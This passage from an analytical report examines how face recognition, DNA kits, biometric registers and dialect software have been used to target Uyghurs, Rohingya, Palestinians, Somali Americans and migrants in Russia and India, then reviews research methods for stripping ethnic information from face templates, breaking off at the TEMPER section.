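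Hikvision later gave a fuller answer to a Danish publication, saying that the function "was not focused on any single ethnic group", that a firmware update had removed it, and that current products did not have it, Biometric Update reported. In July 2022 the company again said that it had stopped. A year later The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) accused it of lying, citing a contract that IPVM had found. According to Biometric Update, the contract was for a "standard configuration" of Hikvision's analysis software with an algorithm that could differentiate Uyghurs. A contractor might have copied an outdated specification, but if the wording was accurate, a buyer would have got the detector without having to order it separately.

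The documents on Dahua are more directly tied to police work. When IPVM exposed the software kit in November 2020, the company denied selling an "ethnicity-focused recognition function". IPVM and the Los Angeles Times then found references to "real-time Uyghur warnings" in Dahua documents from December 2019 and March 2020 about Heart of City, its smart-city software for police. When a camera captures a face that the software classifies as Uyghur, Heart of City can automatically send the police a report. The documents are good evidence that Dahua offered this function to police, but they don't record warnings being sent, although Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police* treats them as proof that warnings were sent.

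Alibaba's detector was part of Cloud Shield, a content moderation service that its cloud division sold to websites. The service scans pictures and video for material a site might want to remove, such as pornography and political content. The Standard's *Alibaba says ethnic tag removed in cloud software* reported that an archived record listed checks for glasses and smiles, and the question "Is it Uighur". Rollet explained that if a Uyghur streamed live video on a site that used Cloud Shield, the software could flag the stream for review or removal.

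Alibaba said it was "dismayed" to learn of the feature. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), the company said that its cloud division had developed the technology in a testing environment and that Alibaba never intended it to be used to target specific groups. Hong Kong Free Press (2020) reported that no customer had deployed it and that Alibaba had "eliminated any ethnic tag" from its products. The statement did not mention Uyghurs. The feature appeared in a guide on the company's public website, where trial features do not usually appear, so the claim that it was only being tested is doubtful. But Healy's evidence does not identify any customer who used the feature, so Alibaba may be right that none did.

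Each of these products combined a purpose-built ethnicity detector with mostly ordinary face-analysis technology. The same cameras and face-detection software served other customers, and the Uyghur label was often one of several outputs of a module that also reported beards and glasses. Alibaba could therefore remove its tag quickly, and Alibaba or anyone else with the module could restore it. Megvii's alarm and Dahua's warnings went further than labelling, because in both cases somebody had also built a rule that alerted the police when the label appeared.

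### From an alarm to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform

A detector's alarm doesn't identify the person, but the companies' documents suggest how police find the name. Software first converts video into searchable records that list each passer-by's attributes. SenseTime's patent gives the example of a search for a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard. An officer who gets an alarm can then check the person's identity card or run the face through face-matching software, and use the name to look up any file the state already has.

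In Xinjiang that file is in the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP, the police system that selects people for investigation. The best account of it is Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression*. The organisation obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use with the platform and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineer it. A subsidiary of CETC, the state-owned military contractor that also controls Hikvision, supplied the platform.

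The platform collects data from checkpoints, cameras (some with face recognition) and devices that pick up the identifying numbers of nearby phones. It combines these with records of vehicles, electricity use and trips to petrol stations, all linked to identity card numbers. When something looks irregular, it sends officials an "investigative mission" to look into the person and report back. Much of this seems to work by simple rules, such as investigating a driver who is not the car's registered owner. Other grounds for suspicion include using too much electricity, leaving one's registered area without police permission, and having any of 51 network tools, such as WhatsApp.

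Most of the triggers Human Rights Watch found were neutral as to ethnicity and religion, but some, such as donating to a mosque, were not. The app's face recognition compared a person with the photograph on an identity card, or compared the photographs on two documents. The app also contained login code from Face++, Megvii's face recognition platform, but Human Rights Watch confirmed that this code did not work, and the company said it had no relationship with the IJOP.

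It is uncertain whether a Uyghur detector ever supplied data to the platform. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Surveillance Tech Series* states that police across the region use Hikvision cameras and Uyghur-identifying software as part of the platform. Healy is more cautious, calling Hikvision's cameras a critical component but noting that the company is not known to have worked with CETC on the design. Human Rights Watch could examine only the app, and how the central system works remains largely unknown.

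The authorities in Xinjiang hardly needed an ethnicity detector, because a state that holds a file on everyone can take ethnicity from the file. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Dake Kang, Associated Press, 2025) describes how officials there graded people, often with a score out of 100 and deductions for things like growing a beard, being aged 15 to 55, or being Uyghur. In a single week of 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and most of them were detained.

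The surveillance technology was also unreliable. A former police officer who checked identity cards found that the cameras often misidentified people, and engineers once had to rush out a fix for a software bug so that hundreds of people wrongly marked as high-risk could be released. Superiors nevertheless told officers that "computers cannot lie". The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that it uses surveillance technology against terrorism and crime and does not target any particular ethnicity.

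An ethnicity detector would matter more outside Xinjiang, where police look for a small number of Uyghurs in a large crowd and may have no local file on them. It is not known whether an alarm in Hangzhou reached the IJOP. Human Rights Watch noticed that officials tracing somebody who had "gone off-grid" could select "has left Xinjiang" from a menu, an option the platform would not need if it shared data with its counterparts elsewhere. Police who did not use the platform could also make their own lists. IPVM's *Uyghur Students Targeted In PRC Police "Anti-Terrorism" Project* describes a tender for a system that would alert police whenever a target entered certain "prevention and control" zones on a map.

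### Evidence since 2024

The tenders continued after the companies' denials. In June 2024 the German outlet Table.Media reported public tenders for software to identify Uyghurs, part of six years of such efforts, and movement profiles of Uyghurs in cities including Shanghai and Chengdu. OECD's *China's AI Surveillance of Uyghurs Raises Human Rights Concerns* (2024) classed this as an active deployment, though tenders alone would not show that the software was in use. Björn Alpermann, a Xinjiang specialist at the University of Würzburg who had found comparable evidence, argued in a report carried by Nordot that the spread of tenders across the country showed the practice was commonplace. In December 2024, Hikvision and Dahua cancelled contracts in Xinjiang, according to Biometric Update. Dahua gave no reason, but both companies were under US sanctions and losing business abroad.

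Kang's September 2025 investigation for the Associated Press drew on leaked emails, government documents and more than 100 interviews, and found that US companies had supplied much of the technology behind Chinese police surveillance. Nvidia and Intel worked with China's three biggest surveillance companies to add AI to their cameras until sanctions stopped the work. Huawei and Megvii had run their 2018 test on an Nvidia chip, though IPVM did not know whether Nvidia was aware of this. Nvidia told the Associated Press that it makes no surveillance systems and does not work with police in China. In 2019 Dell's official account on the Chinese app WeChat promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition", made with a Chinese surveillance firm. The phrase could mean that the software sorted people by race, or that it recognised faces of every race equally well. Dell said that it follows export controls.

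IBM licensed a Shanghai company, Landasoft, to sell Chinese police its i2 program, which finds connections in police data. Landasoft then copied i2, according to leaked emails and records, and its own version powered the IJOP. CETC appears to have been the main contractor and Landasoft a software supplier, though the published accounts don't explain how their work was connected. IBM said that it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, has barred sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and has no record of any sale of i2 to the Xinjiang police. Even if all of this is true, IBM's safeguards would not have affected Landasoft's copy.

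Police can also single out a group by the language it writes in. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, shows that the Chinese state is paying for large language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean to monitor what people write and say. Commercial models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, handle these languages poorly because few companies will spend heavily on a language with a few million speakers. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing to fill that gap. Its researchers collect posts in the four languages, including pictures, emoticons and video, and want to build a platform that tracks opinion, gives early warning and supports decisions. They also intend to cover countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

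Much of this evidence comes from the laboratory's own website, so it is stronger on what the laboratory intends than on what it has achieved, although Ryan and colleagues say some systems are already in testing. The evidence also shows how a government gets past the barrier that protects small minorities from commercial technology.

Research published in 2026 concentrates on infrastructure. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a study for C4ADS, a Washington research group, in which Mishel Kondi searched more than 300,000 procurement records for surveillance projects in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. In separate work from May, C4ADS (2026) found references to American and Taiwanese technology in Xinjiang data centre documents from 2024 and 2025, years after the first sanctions. By August, Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) had described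 a decade of severe repression amounting to crimes against humanity.

Hikvision and Huawei now ship cameras with built-in vision and language models, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. The uses it describes are detecting erratic driving, gathering crowds, unauthorised entry and people in distress on bridges, and do not include detecting ethnicity. But an operator of a general model may be able to type in a description of the people to look for. Companies would then not need to list a Uyghur label in a manual, where IPVM could find it.

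## Face matching, language and genetic tools used on groups

Chinese companies trained software to recognise Uyghurs. Other governments that have used identification tools against a group have mostly taken existing tools with no ethnic label, such as face matchers, refugee registers or forensic DNA kits, and changed the users or the targets.

Some of these tools were used on Rohingya, Uyghurs and Palestinians in Gaza, groups whose wider treatment a court or UN body has linked to persecution or other crimes against humanity. Those findings concern each group's treatment as a whole, and the tools are at most a small part of it. In Minnesota, Maharashtra and St Petersburg, the complaint is discriminatory enforcement.

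### The Rohingya register

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. UN investigators said the crackdown amounted to genocide, according to Malay Mail (2021). In 2019 judges at the International Criminal Court authorised an investigation into crimes including persecution.

The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, registered the refugees in Bangladesh's camps so that the government could issue the identity cards they needed for aid and services. The records included photographs, fingerprints and biographical details. Human Rights Watch (2021) found that Bangladesh then passed refugees' data to Myanmar to prepare for their possible return. Rana, in the newspaper Eastern Eye, reported that more than 800,000 people were affected.

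Myanmar, the state that the people in the file had fled, could now use it, and nobody had to alter a model. The file needed no ethnic label because nearly everyone in it was Rohingya, just as a police list made up of one community's photographs needs none.

The dispute is about whether the refugees consented. Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, most of whom had not understood that Myanmar might get their data. One said that an official did ask him, but "I could not say no because I needed the Smart Card". UNHCR denied any wrongdoing, saying that it had explained the purpose and that no Rohingya were put at risk, according to Biometric Update's *UNHCR shared Rohingya biometric data ‘without consent’*. Twenty-four interviews are few for a register of that size, but UNHCR staff also told Human Rights Watch that they had not discussed any specific risks with refugees before registering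 them.

The agency also never assessed the risks of handling the data, although its own rules required it to. It had received at least one public warning. In *The UN’s refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, Rahman recalled writing in 2017 that the data could lead to refugees being returned against their will, and that biometric data is virtually impossible to get rid of once shared. UNHCR could have withheld the records or set conditions before sharing them, but it could not retrieve them from Myanmar afterward.

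### DNA kits in Xinjiang and Tibet

A forensic DNA kit copies short stretches of DNA whose length varies from person to person. A machine measures the copies and produces a list of numbers that police can compare with others in a database, much as a face recognition system compares templates. Close relatives share many of the numbers, so a sample from one man can lead police to his brother. The numbers don't show anyone's ethnicity, but police don't need that information to target a group if they collect samples from a whole community.

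Thermo Fisher Scientific, an American company, told Radio Free Asia that it sells DNA collection kits for tracking down criminals, stopping human trafficking and freeing the unjustly accused (*US biotech firm halts sales of DNA collection kits in Tibet*, 2024). In February 2019 the company stopped selling them in Xinjiang. It had not answered questions from Human Rights Watch and members of Congress for more than a year, and then the New York Times exposed the sales. Thermo Fisher attributed its decision to "fact-specific assessments", an explanation that Human Rights Watch found inadequate in *Thermo Fisher’s Necessary, But Insufficient, Step in China* (2019). In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups in the region may amount to crimes against humanity.

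Thermo Fisher kept selling DNA kits in Tibet for four more years. Chinese authorities collected between 900,000 and 1.2 million samples there over six years, including from children, according to Biometric Update's *Thermo Fisher will no longer sell DNA kits in Tibet*. The higher figure is about a third of the region's population, far more people than criminal investigations would involve. In January 2023 Thermo Fisher told US lawmakers that it was confident police in Tibet were using its products for casework and forensics. A few months later it decided to stop selling there, "based on a number of factors". Axios reported the decision in January 2024 in *Thermo Fisher halts DNA collection kit sales in Tibet*.

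Thermo Fisher never conceded that anything had gone wrong. It said that its Tibetan sales had been "consistent with routine forensic investigation in an area of this size", according to Fortune's *A US biotech company has halted sales of DNA kits in Tibet* (2024). If that is true, most of the kits used for a million samples must have come from other suppliers or through other Chinese provinces, and the company's withdrawal would have done little to slow the collection.

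Wang and Moreau (2024), of Human Rights Watch and the University of Leuven, worried about the second route because Thermo Fisher had said nothing about sales to police in the rest of China. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wanted the company to stop selling the kits anywhere in the country. A kit maker has one advantage over a software company, because police use up kits and have to buy more, while a copied program keeps working. That advantage lasts only as long as nobody else sells police equivalent kits.

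### Google Photos and Corsight in Gaza

Google Photos is a consumer app that groups pictures of the same face, so someone who labels one photo of a cousin can find the others. In March 2024 the New York Times, citing Israeli intelligence officers, military officials and soldiers, reported that Israeli military intelligence was using it in Gaza, together with software from the Israeli face recognition company Corsight. According to the Jerusalem Post's *IDF enhances wartime surveillance, deploys facial recognition in Gaza*, the military uploaded its own database of known persons, and the software searched for them.

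The Israeli military first used facial recognition software to look for Israelis whom Hamas had taken hostage on 7 October 2023. After the ground offensive began, it increasingly used the same software to find anyone with ties to Hamas or other armed groups so that it could arrest them, according to an extract that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published. The software could pick faces out of crowds and grainy drone footage.

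The scanning covered the whole population, and the officers described a programme that collected and catalogued Palestinians' faces without their knowledge or consent. A list of suspected fighters is not by itself a list of Palestinians, and an army at war can be expected to keep one. According to West Point's Lieber Institute, the UN humanitarian office reported in November 2023 that soldiers had ordered displaced people to show their identity documents and undergo what appeared to be a face scan. One officer said that the technology had at times wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants. Three of the people who spoke to the newspaper did so because they thought the programme misused time and resources.

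The Israeli military would not discuss its activity in Gaza, but said that it tries to minimise harm to uninvolved people. Google replied that Google Photos is free, available to anyone, and does not identify unknown people. This is accurate but does not address the military's use of Google Photos, since the military supplied the names itself. The Intercept (2024) argued that this use conflicted with Google's published rules. The company and the military apparently did not collaborate directly, according to Engadget's *Israel’s military reportedly used Google Photos to identify civilians in Gaza*.

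Google runs the service on its own servers, so it could have closed the accounts if it had identified them. Microsoft took a similar step in 2025 when it cut off an Israeli military unit from some of its services. But Google would probably have had to look inside private albums to find the accounts, and an album full of strangers' faces might belong to a wedding photographer. Corsight's control is less clear, because it depends on the contract and on whose machines run the software.

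In November 2024, judges at the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister on charges that include persecution. Israel rejects the charges, which rest largely on the denial of food, water and medicine to Gaza's civilians and do not concern face recognition.

### Mobile Fortify

Agents of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify in the field since May 2025. An agent points the phone at somebody's face, and the app searches passport, visa and border records for a match. The Japanese company NEC supplies the matching technology, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. Mother Jones (2026) reported that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times before the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, publicly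 acknowledged it in January 2026.

The app reuses a system that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the border agency, built to check travellers as they enter and leave the country. Leaked emails made this public in June 2025, in 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which summarises an internal privacy document from that February, sets out the steps:

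1. The phone sends a photograph to CBP's Traveler Verification Service.
2. If the service finds no match, the agent can capture the person's fingerprints with the phone's camera, and the app compares them with the government's largest biometric database.
3. The app keeps the photograph and any prints for 15 years, even if they match nothing and even if the person is a citizen.

Nobody can decline a scan. The retention rule differs sharply from the one at the airport. In 2023 a senior CBP official in New York said the agency kept citizens' data for no more than 12 hours, according to the same Mother Jones article.

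Matching is also harder on the street. At an airport, the service can compare a passenger with the people booked on the flight. An agent in a car park has no such list, and the databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). If a search covered all of them, it would produce about one wrong match on average, even at a false match rate of one in a billion.

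DHS has published no error rate for ICE's facial recognition app. A CBP official testified that the app returned two different wrong names for one detained woman, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. ICE has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status. CBP, which developed the app, doesn't treat a face match as definitive and checks identity documents when there is a problem with a match, according to a coalition letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2025). So ICE adopted much the same software without this safeguard.

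The app has no ethnic category, but in Minnesota the agents' choice of whom to stop connected it to an ethnic group. In December 2025 DHS began Operation Metro Surge, which at its peak put more than 3,000 immigration officers in the state, mostly around Minneapolis and St Paul. Three citizens sued. In *Hussen v. Noem* (2026), Judge Eric Tostrud of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota described what happened to one of them, Mubashir Hussen, a Somali American who ran when an officer got out of an unmarked car. Officers handcuffed him. He told them he was a citizen, and one replied that it didn't matter. He refused a face scan in the car. They took him to an ICE office, scanned his face there by force, and then told him to walk the seven miles back in freezing weather.

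Another Somali American, the Uber driver Abdikafi Abdurahman Abdullahi, was waiting for a fare at Minneapolis airport in January when about a dozen agents surrounded his car. One told him, "I can hear you don't have the same accent as me." An agent scanned his face, and according to Abdullahi, the app returned the profile of someone named Ali. The agents eventually gave up and left. DHS declined to answer Mother Jones's questions about his account.

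In both cases the scan came after the stop, so the app did not choose these men. It probably makes such stops easier, though, since an agent who doesn't know who someone is can hope to get a name within seconds. Ethnicity is also a poor guide to immigration status. According to census figures in the ruling, Minnesota has about 76,000 people of Somali descent, and around 94% of them are citizens. If an agent stopped Somalis at random, nearly all of the people stopped would be citizens, even if the app made no mistakes.

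Judge Tostrud found "compelling and troubling" evidence of racial profiling (Nesterak, 2026, *Judge finds ‘compelling and troubling’ evidence of racial profiling by federal agents*). The judge concluded that the agencies had "likely maintained unconstitutional policies" but refused an injunction, because the operation had shrunk and the plaintiffs could not show that they were about to be stopped again. The findings are preliminary, would not bind a trial court, and rest mostly on the plaintiffs' evidence, since the government called no witnesses and disputed only a handful of several dozen accounts. The ACLU of Minnesota has since moved to drop the suit and filed claims with the government, which the law requires before its clients can sue for damages. Its announcement states that the court found unconstitutional conduct, which is stronger than the ruling's "likely".

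The government denies that it had unlawful policies. The *Operation Metro Surge Fact Sheet* gives the operation's purpose as deporting violent criminals who were in the country illegally. DHS calls Mobile Fortify a lawful tool for verifying identity and immigration status, and its *AI Use Case Inventory* presents the app as a way to help officers in the field who have to work with limited information spread over several systems. The inventory also rates the app as high-impact. A Trump administration memo gave agencies until April 2026 to bring such uses up to minimum standards or stop them. FedScoop reported that ICE had deployed the app before finishing its impact assessment or its plan for monitoring harm to civil liberties.

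Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, argue that using face recognition in immigration enforcement raises concerns under the UN convention against racial discrimination. They argue that such software works less well on darker faces and that agents scan Black migrants more often. The second problem would remain even if NEC's software made no errors.

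Agents have also scanned people protesting against the operation or watching it. In January, ICE agents told at least seven American citizens that they were being recorded with face recognition, according to The New York Times' *How ICE already knows who Minneapolis protesters are* (2026). One of the citizens lost her trusted-traveller privileges three days after an agent greeted her by name, and DHS gave no explanation.

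The number of users is also growing. A DHS document describes an app for local police who carry out immigration enforcement under agreements with ICE, and *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that more than a thousand agencies could get it. CBP or DHS could switch off the service behind both apps at any time. NEC could have refused the work or written limits into its contract, but it probably can't do much now.

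### Accent and dialect

The agent at Minneapolis airport judged Abdullahi by ear. The government of Maharashtra, the Indian state that includes Mumbai, wants software to do something similar. In January 2026 its chief minister, Devendra Fadnavis, announced that the state and the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay were developing a tool to help find people he called illegal Bangladeshis. According to Scroll, it would analyse speech patterns, tone and word usage, and officials also expect it to pick out Rohingya. *Maharashtra, IIT Bombay Plans AI-Based Language Tool To Flag Suspected Bangladeshi Nationals* (Gupta, 2026) reports a budget of 30 million rupees.

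Germany's migration office has used dialect software since 2017 to help check asylum claims. Several EU countries and Turkey tested the technology and decided that it was not "mature enough", according to Tech Policy Press. The German program checks where applicants say they come from, whereas Maharashtra's would look for suspects among people who have made no claim. That is a much harder problem for the same technique, and it would expose many more people to its mistakes.

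Fadnavis put the tool's success rate at up to 60%, according to The Observer Post's *Maharashtra developing AI tool with IIT Bombay to identify ‘illegal Bangladeshis’*, but did not explain what the figure measured. If it means the tool correctly classifies 60% of Bangladeshi nationals and 60% of everyone else, and one in 100 people screened is a Bangladeshi national, then about one in 67 people flagged would be a Bangladeshi national.

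More training data would raise the score but wouldn't remove the main problem, which is that Bengali is spoken on both sides of the border and the way people speak doesn't reliably show which side they come from. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Citizenship at the Altar of Algorithms* calls this the tool's foundational flaw. An Indian citizen from a border district may sound more like people across the border than like someone from Kolkata. Even a tool that identified dialects perfectly would therefore flag citizens, and most of them would probably be poor migrant workers from eastern India.

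According to The Tatva, officials say that the tool is still in development, that it will only assist the authorities, and that they will not treat its output as final proof of nationality. This would limit the tool's power if police had to find independent evidence before detaining anyone, but critics doubt that they will. The Quint notes that the state has also approved a permanent detention centre for foreign nationals, and describes the tool as a way of sending vulnerable people there. The state commissioned the software for this purpose rather than adapting a finished product, so the institute could have declined to build it.

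### St Petersburg's cameras

In February 2025 a St Petersburg official, Oleg Kapitanov, said the city would add ethnicity recognition to about 8,000 of its 102,000 surveillance cameras to help prevent "ethnic enclaves" and social tension. The city had already paid 38.4 million roubles, about $430,000, for software licences from a vendor it did not name, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Chinese police have bought the same kind of software.

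Meduza (2025) found it unclear how the technology was supposed to work. According to a later official account, it is working on a much larger scale than planned. The Insider reported that an official named Nikonov said about 50,000 cameras could now distinguish six types of "races and nationalities", among them people from the Caucasus, Central Asia and East Asia. The software reportedly detects concentrations of these groups in particular districts, and police use the data to decide where to act, including against overcrowded flats where many migrants register. Nikonov offered no results, and his description of a system he is promoting is weak evidence that it sorts faces correctly.

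Counting people by district takes less accuracy than identifying one person. If the software makes mistakes at roughly the same rate everywhere, a district with many Central Asian residents will still stand out from its neighbours, and police can go there and check documents. Police could therefore still use the system even if it were poor at classifying individual faces.

For years, Russian companies had offered functions that classify faces by ethnicity. IPVM's *Russian Face Rec Suppliers Offer Ethnicity Analytics, Raising Alarm* (2021) found them in several products. One supplier, AxxonSoft, said the function had come with face recognition engines from two other firms, Tevian and VisionLabs, and that AxxonSoft had disabled it. Weeks later Moscow invited bids to upgrade its camera network and planned to let police filter searches by race, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). AxxonSoft's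 decision stopped its own customers from using the function, but the engines were still on sale to other buyers.

ADC Memorial (2025), an anti-discrimination group, condemned the St Petersburg plan as ethnic profiling aimed at migrants and cited a 2020 recommendation by the UN committee on racial discrimination. The city presents the plan as a way to keep the peace between communities. The city has not published rules on what police may do with the counts.

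### Where each tool changed

In the Chinese case, the makers themselves made the decisive change by training their software to output an ethnic label. In most of the other cases, somebody else made it by choosing whom to sample, search for or scan, or by giving the records to a new user. Makers in those cases had the best chance of stopping the change where the tool still depended on them, because it ran on their servers or customers had to keep buying supplies.

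| Case | Original purpose | Step at which the change happened | Could the maker have stopped it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uyghur detection in Chinese policing | Face analysis for cameras and online services | Training: companies added an ethnic label, and some added a police alarm | Yes, by leaving out the label |
| Rohingya register | Identity cards for aid | User: Bangladesh passed the records to Myanmar | UNHCR could have before it shared the data, but not afterwards |
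| DNA kits in Xinjiang and Tibet | Criminal forensics | List: police sampled large parts of the population | Partly: Thermo Fisher ended regional sales, but police elsewhere in China could still buy |
| Google Photos in Gaza | Organising personal photographs | User and list: the military uploaded its own database | Possibly, by closing the accounts, if Google could find them |
| Corsight in Gaza | Commercial face recognition | List: hostages first, then suspected militants | By refusing the sale; later control would depend on the contract |
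| Mobile Fortify | Checking travellers at the border | User and place: ICE took the system onto the street, and agents chose whom to scan | CBP and DHS could have, since they run it; NEC probably only by contract |
| Maharashtra dialect tool | Screening suspected migrants from the outset | Design: the state commissioned it for this use | Yes, by declining to build it |
| St Petersburg cameras | General street surveillance | Software: the city bought an ethnicity function | The software vendor could have withheld it; the camera makers probably could not |

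## Removing ethnic information from face recognition data

After Bangladesh passed the Rohingya records to Myanmar, nobody could get them back. Storing less information in the first place is one way to limit that kind of damage. A face recognition system only needs templates that show whether two photographs are of the same person, but the templates also reveal ethnicity because the system tends to give people of the same ethnicity similar templates. Researchers call the attempt to remove such traits soft-biometric privacy. A soft biometric is a trait, such as gender, age or ethnicity, that describes a person but isn't enough to identify them.

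Most of the methods leave the face recognition network unchanged. Öztürk and colleagues point out that retraining it would change every embedding, so everyone would have to enrol again. Instead, the operator puts each embedding through an extra calculation, called a transform, and stores the output as the template. New photographs go through the same network and transform before the comparison.

### Scoring a method

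A method for removing ethnic information needs a score for recognition as well as one for hiding ethnicity, because a system that stored the same template for everybody would hide ethnicity perfectly and recognise nobody. The true match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that the system accepts, and the false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that it wrongly accepts. Testers adjust the acceptance threshold to reach a chosen false match rate, then measure the true match rate. Öztürk and colleagues mostly use a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. At that setting, a system would wrongly accept about 15,600 of the roughly 15.6 million different-person comparisons in their main test collection.

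Leakage measures how much ethnic information remains in the face templates. It is the highest balanced accuracy that any of four kinds of classifier reaches at predicting ethnicity when trained on some people's templates and tested on other people's. The ethnic labels are African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian, so random guessing scores 25%.

Öztürk and colleagues had 3.1 million labelled photographs to train on. Their embeddings came from an ArcFace network trained on a cleaned version of a face dataset that Microsoft later withdrew. Before they removed any ethnic information, the true match rate was 97.6% and the best classifier predicted ethnicity with 90.0% accuracy. This suggests that Terhörst and colleagues' low scores on ArcFace embeddings did come from having too few examples.

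### Why perfect hiding is impossible

A face recognition template cannot both identify people perfectly and hide their ethnicity perfectly. Let R be the stored template, Y the person's identity and C their ethnic label. The short proof uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty. Entropy is zero when a value is certain, and two bits when four groups are equally likely. H(C | R) is the uncertainty about a person's ethnic label that remains once you have the template.

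1. If recognition is perfect, R determines Y.
2. Each person has one label, so Y determines C.
3. R therefore determines C, which means H(C | R) = 0.
4. Perfect hiding would require H(C | R) = H(C), and H(C) is greater than zero whenever there is more than one group.

This proof is about what the template determines, which may be more than an outsider can work out from it. If a system gave every person a random code number, the code would determine the person, and so their group, but someone who had never seen that code before would learn nothing from it. A face recognition system can't use random codes, because it has to compute the template from the face, and two photographs of a stranger must give nearly the same template. It can still be designed to hide ethnicity from people who don't already know whose template they are looking at, which is the case the leakage score measures.

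Removing ethnic information from face data is hard if the data must still work for recognition. *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2021) exploits the fact that face matchers confuse people of the same gender or race more often than people who differ. A transform that preserves recognition has to keep similar faces similar, so it also preserves many of these confusions. An attacker who can run the transform on their own labelled photographs can compare a protected template with the results and guess the person's gender or race from the closest matches. The researchers tried this on two published methods that had reportedly reduced gender prediction to near chance, and they classified gender correctly up to about 90% of the time.

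### Dropping coordinates and erasing directions

The simplest methods delete the numbers in a face embedding that reveal the most about a trait such as ethnicity. IVE trains a set of decision trees to predict the trait, ranks the embedding's coordinates by how much the trees rely on them, and removes the highest-ranked ones in batches. Multi-IVE does the same with principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most.

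Öztürk and colleagues compared these methods with a control that ignores the trait and keeps only the leading principal components. The control did better, with a true match rate of 92.0% and a gender leakage of 70.7% using 42 of 512 components. Multi-IVE, which kept 128 components chosen with the help of gender labels, had a true match rate of 90.2% and a leakage of 75.2%. Much of what these methods achieve seems to come from storing fewer numbers, regardless of which ones are kept.

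Linear erasure is more precise about what it removes. INLP trains a linear classifier for the trait, removes the directions that classifier used, trains another on what is left, and repeats. LEACE does it in one calculation. *LEACE* (2023) contains a proof that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average embedding. (The proof measures "better" by the kinds of loss that such classifiers normally train on.) It is therefore enough to make the averages equal, and the smallest change that does so is

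r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where x is the embedding and μ the average of all embeddings. W rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that correlate with the group, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For four groups this removes at most three directions out of 512, which is why recognition hardly suffers.

Even when two groups have equal averages, a more flexible classifier can still tell them apart. Suppose one coordinate is −2 or 2, equally often, for members of a group, and −1 or 1, equally often, for everybody else. Both averages are 0, so LEACE changes nothing, and a trained linear classifier gives the coordinate no weight. A classifier that uses the distance from zero gets every case right.

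Face embeddings contain many patterns that linear classifiers miss but neural networks can use to predict gender and ethnicity. After LEACE, a linear classifier's score on gender fell from 65.1% to 48.0%, while a neural network's went from 95.8% to 96.0%. On ethnicity, the linear classifier scored 26.0% after LEACE and the neural network 89.5%. INLP did little better, with ethnicity leakage of at least 88.4% at every setting that could still recognise people. The mathematical guarantee holds only for linear classifiers, and someone who steals a database can use a neural network instead.

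Linear leakage can also remain within subgroups of the data. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied LEACE to embeddings from four general image models and tested 85 pairs of attributes in a collection of celebrity photographs. LEACE equalised the averages over the whole collection, but the sensitive attribute often remained readable among people who shared the other attribute. The more strongly the two attributes were associated, the more the test results for the whole collection differed from those within subgroups. An operator who finds no leakage across a whole template file may therefore miss leakage among, say, the women in it. Testing a linear classifier on the data that LEACE was fitted to is even less informative, because LEACE guarantees a chance-level score on that data.

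### Training against a classifier, and splitting the embedding

Another family of methods trains the transform against a classifier that predicts the trait from the template. Training alternates between the two, with the transform changing to make the classifier fail. SensitiveNets works roughly like this, with an extra term that keeps the templates of each person's photographs close together. In the original evaluation, the reported accuracy of ethnicity predictions fell from 98.8% to 53.5%, according to a comparison by Osorio-Roig and colleagues. Öztürk and colleagues had to rebuild the method because it has no public code, and its description left the classifier's design unclear. One of their two versions never got ethnicity leakage below 85.7%. The other reached 49.3%, with a true match rate of 60.7%.

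A transform can learn to defeat the classifier it is trained against without removing the trait. In one experiment by Öztürk and colleagues, that classifier scored at most 51.8% on predicting gender, but a new classifier trained afterwards on the same templates scored at least 62.2%. The first classifier's score is therefore almost no evidence of privacy.

Split encoders try to separate identity from the trait to be hidden. PFRNet has one code for each, and a decoder that rebuilds the embedding from both. Training pushes the identity code to have the same average and spread in every group, and only this code goes into the database. In the new tests, at PFRNet's strongest setting, gender could be predicted from the stored codes no better than chance, but the true match rate fell below 0.1%. The stored codes all pointed in nearly the same direction, so the system could no longer tell people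 apart.

### TEMPER

TEMPER, which Öztürk and colleagues built at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, borrows from most of these methods. It works as follows.

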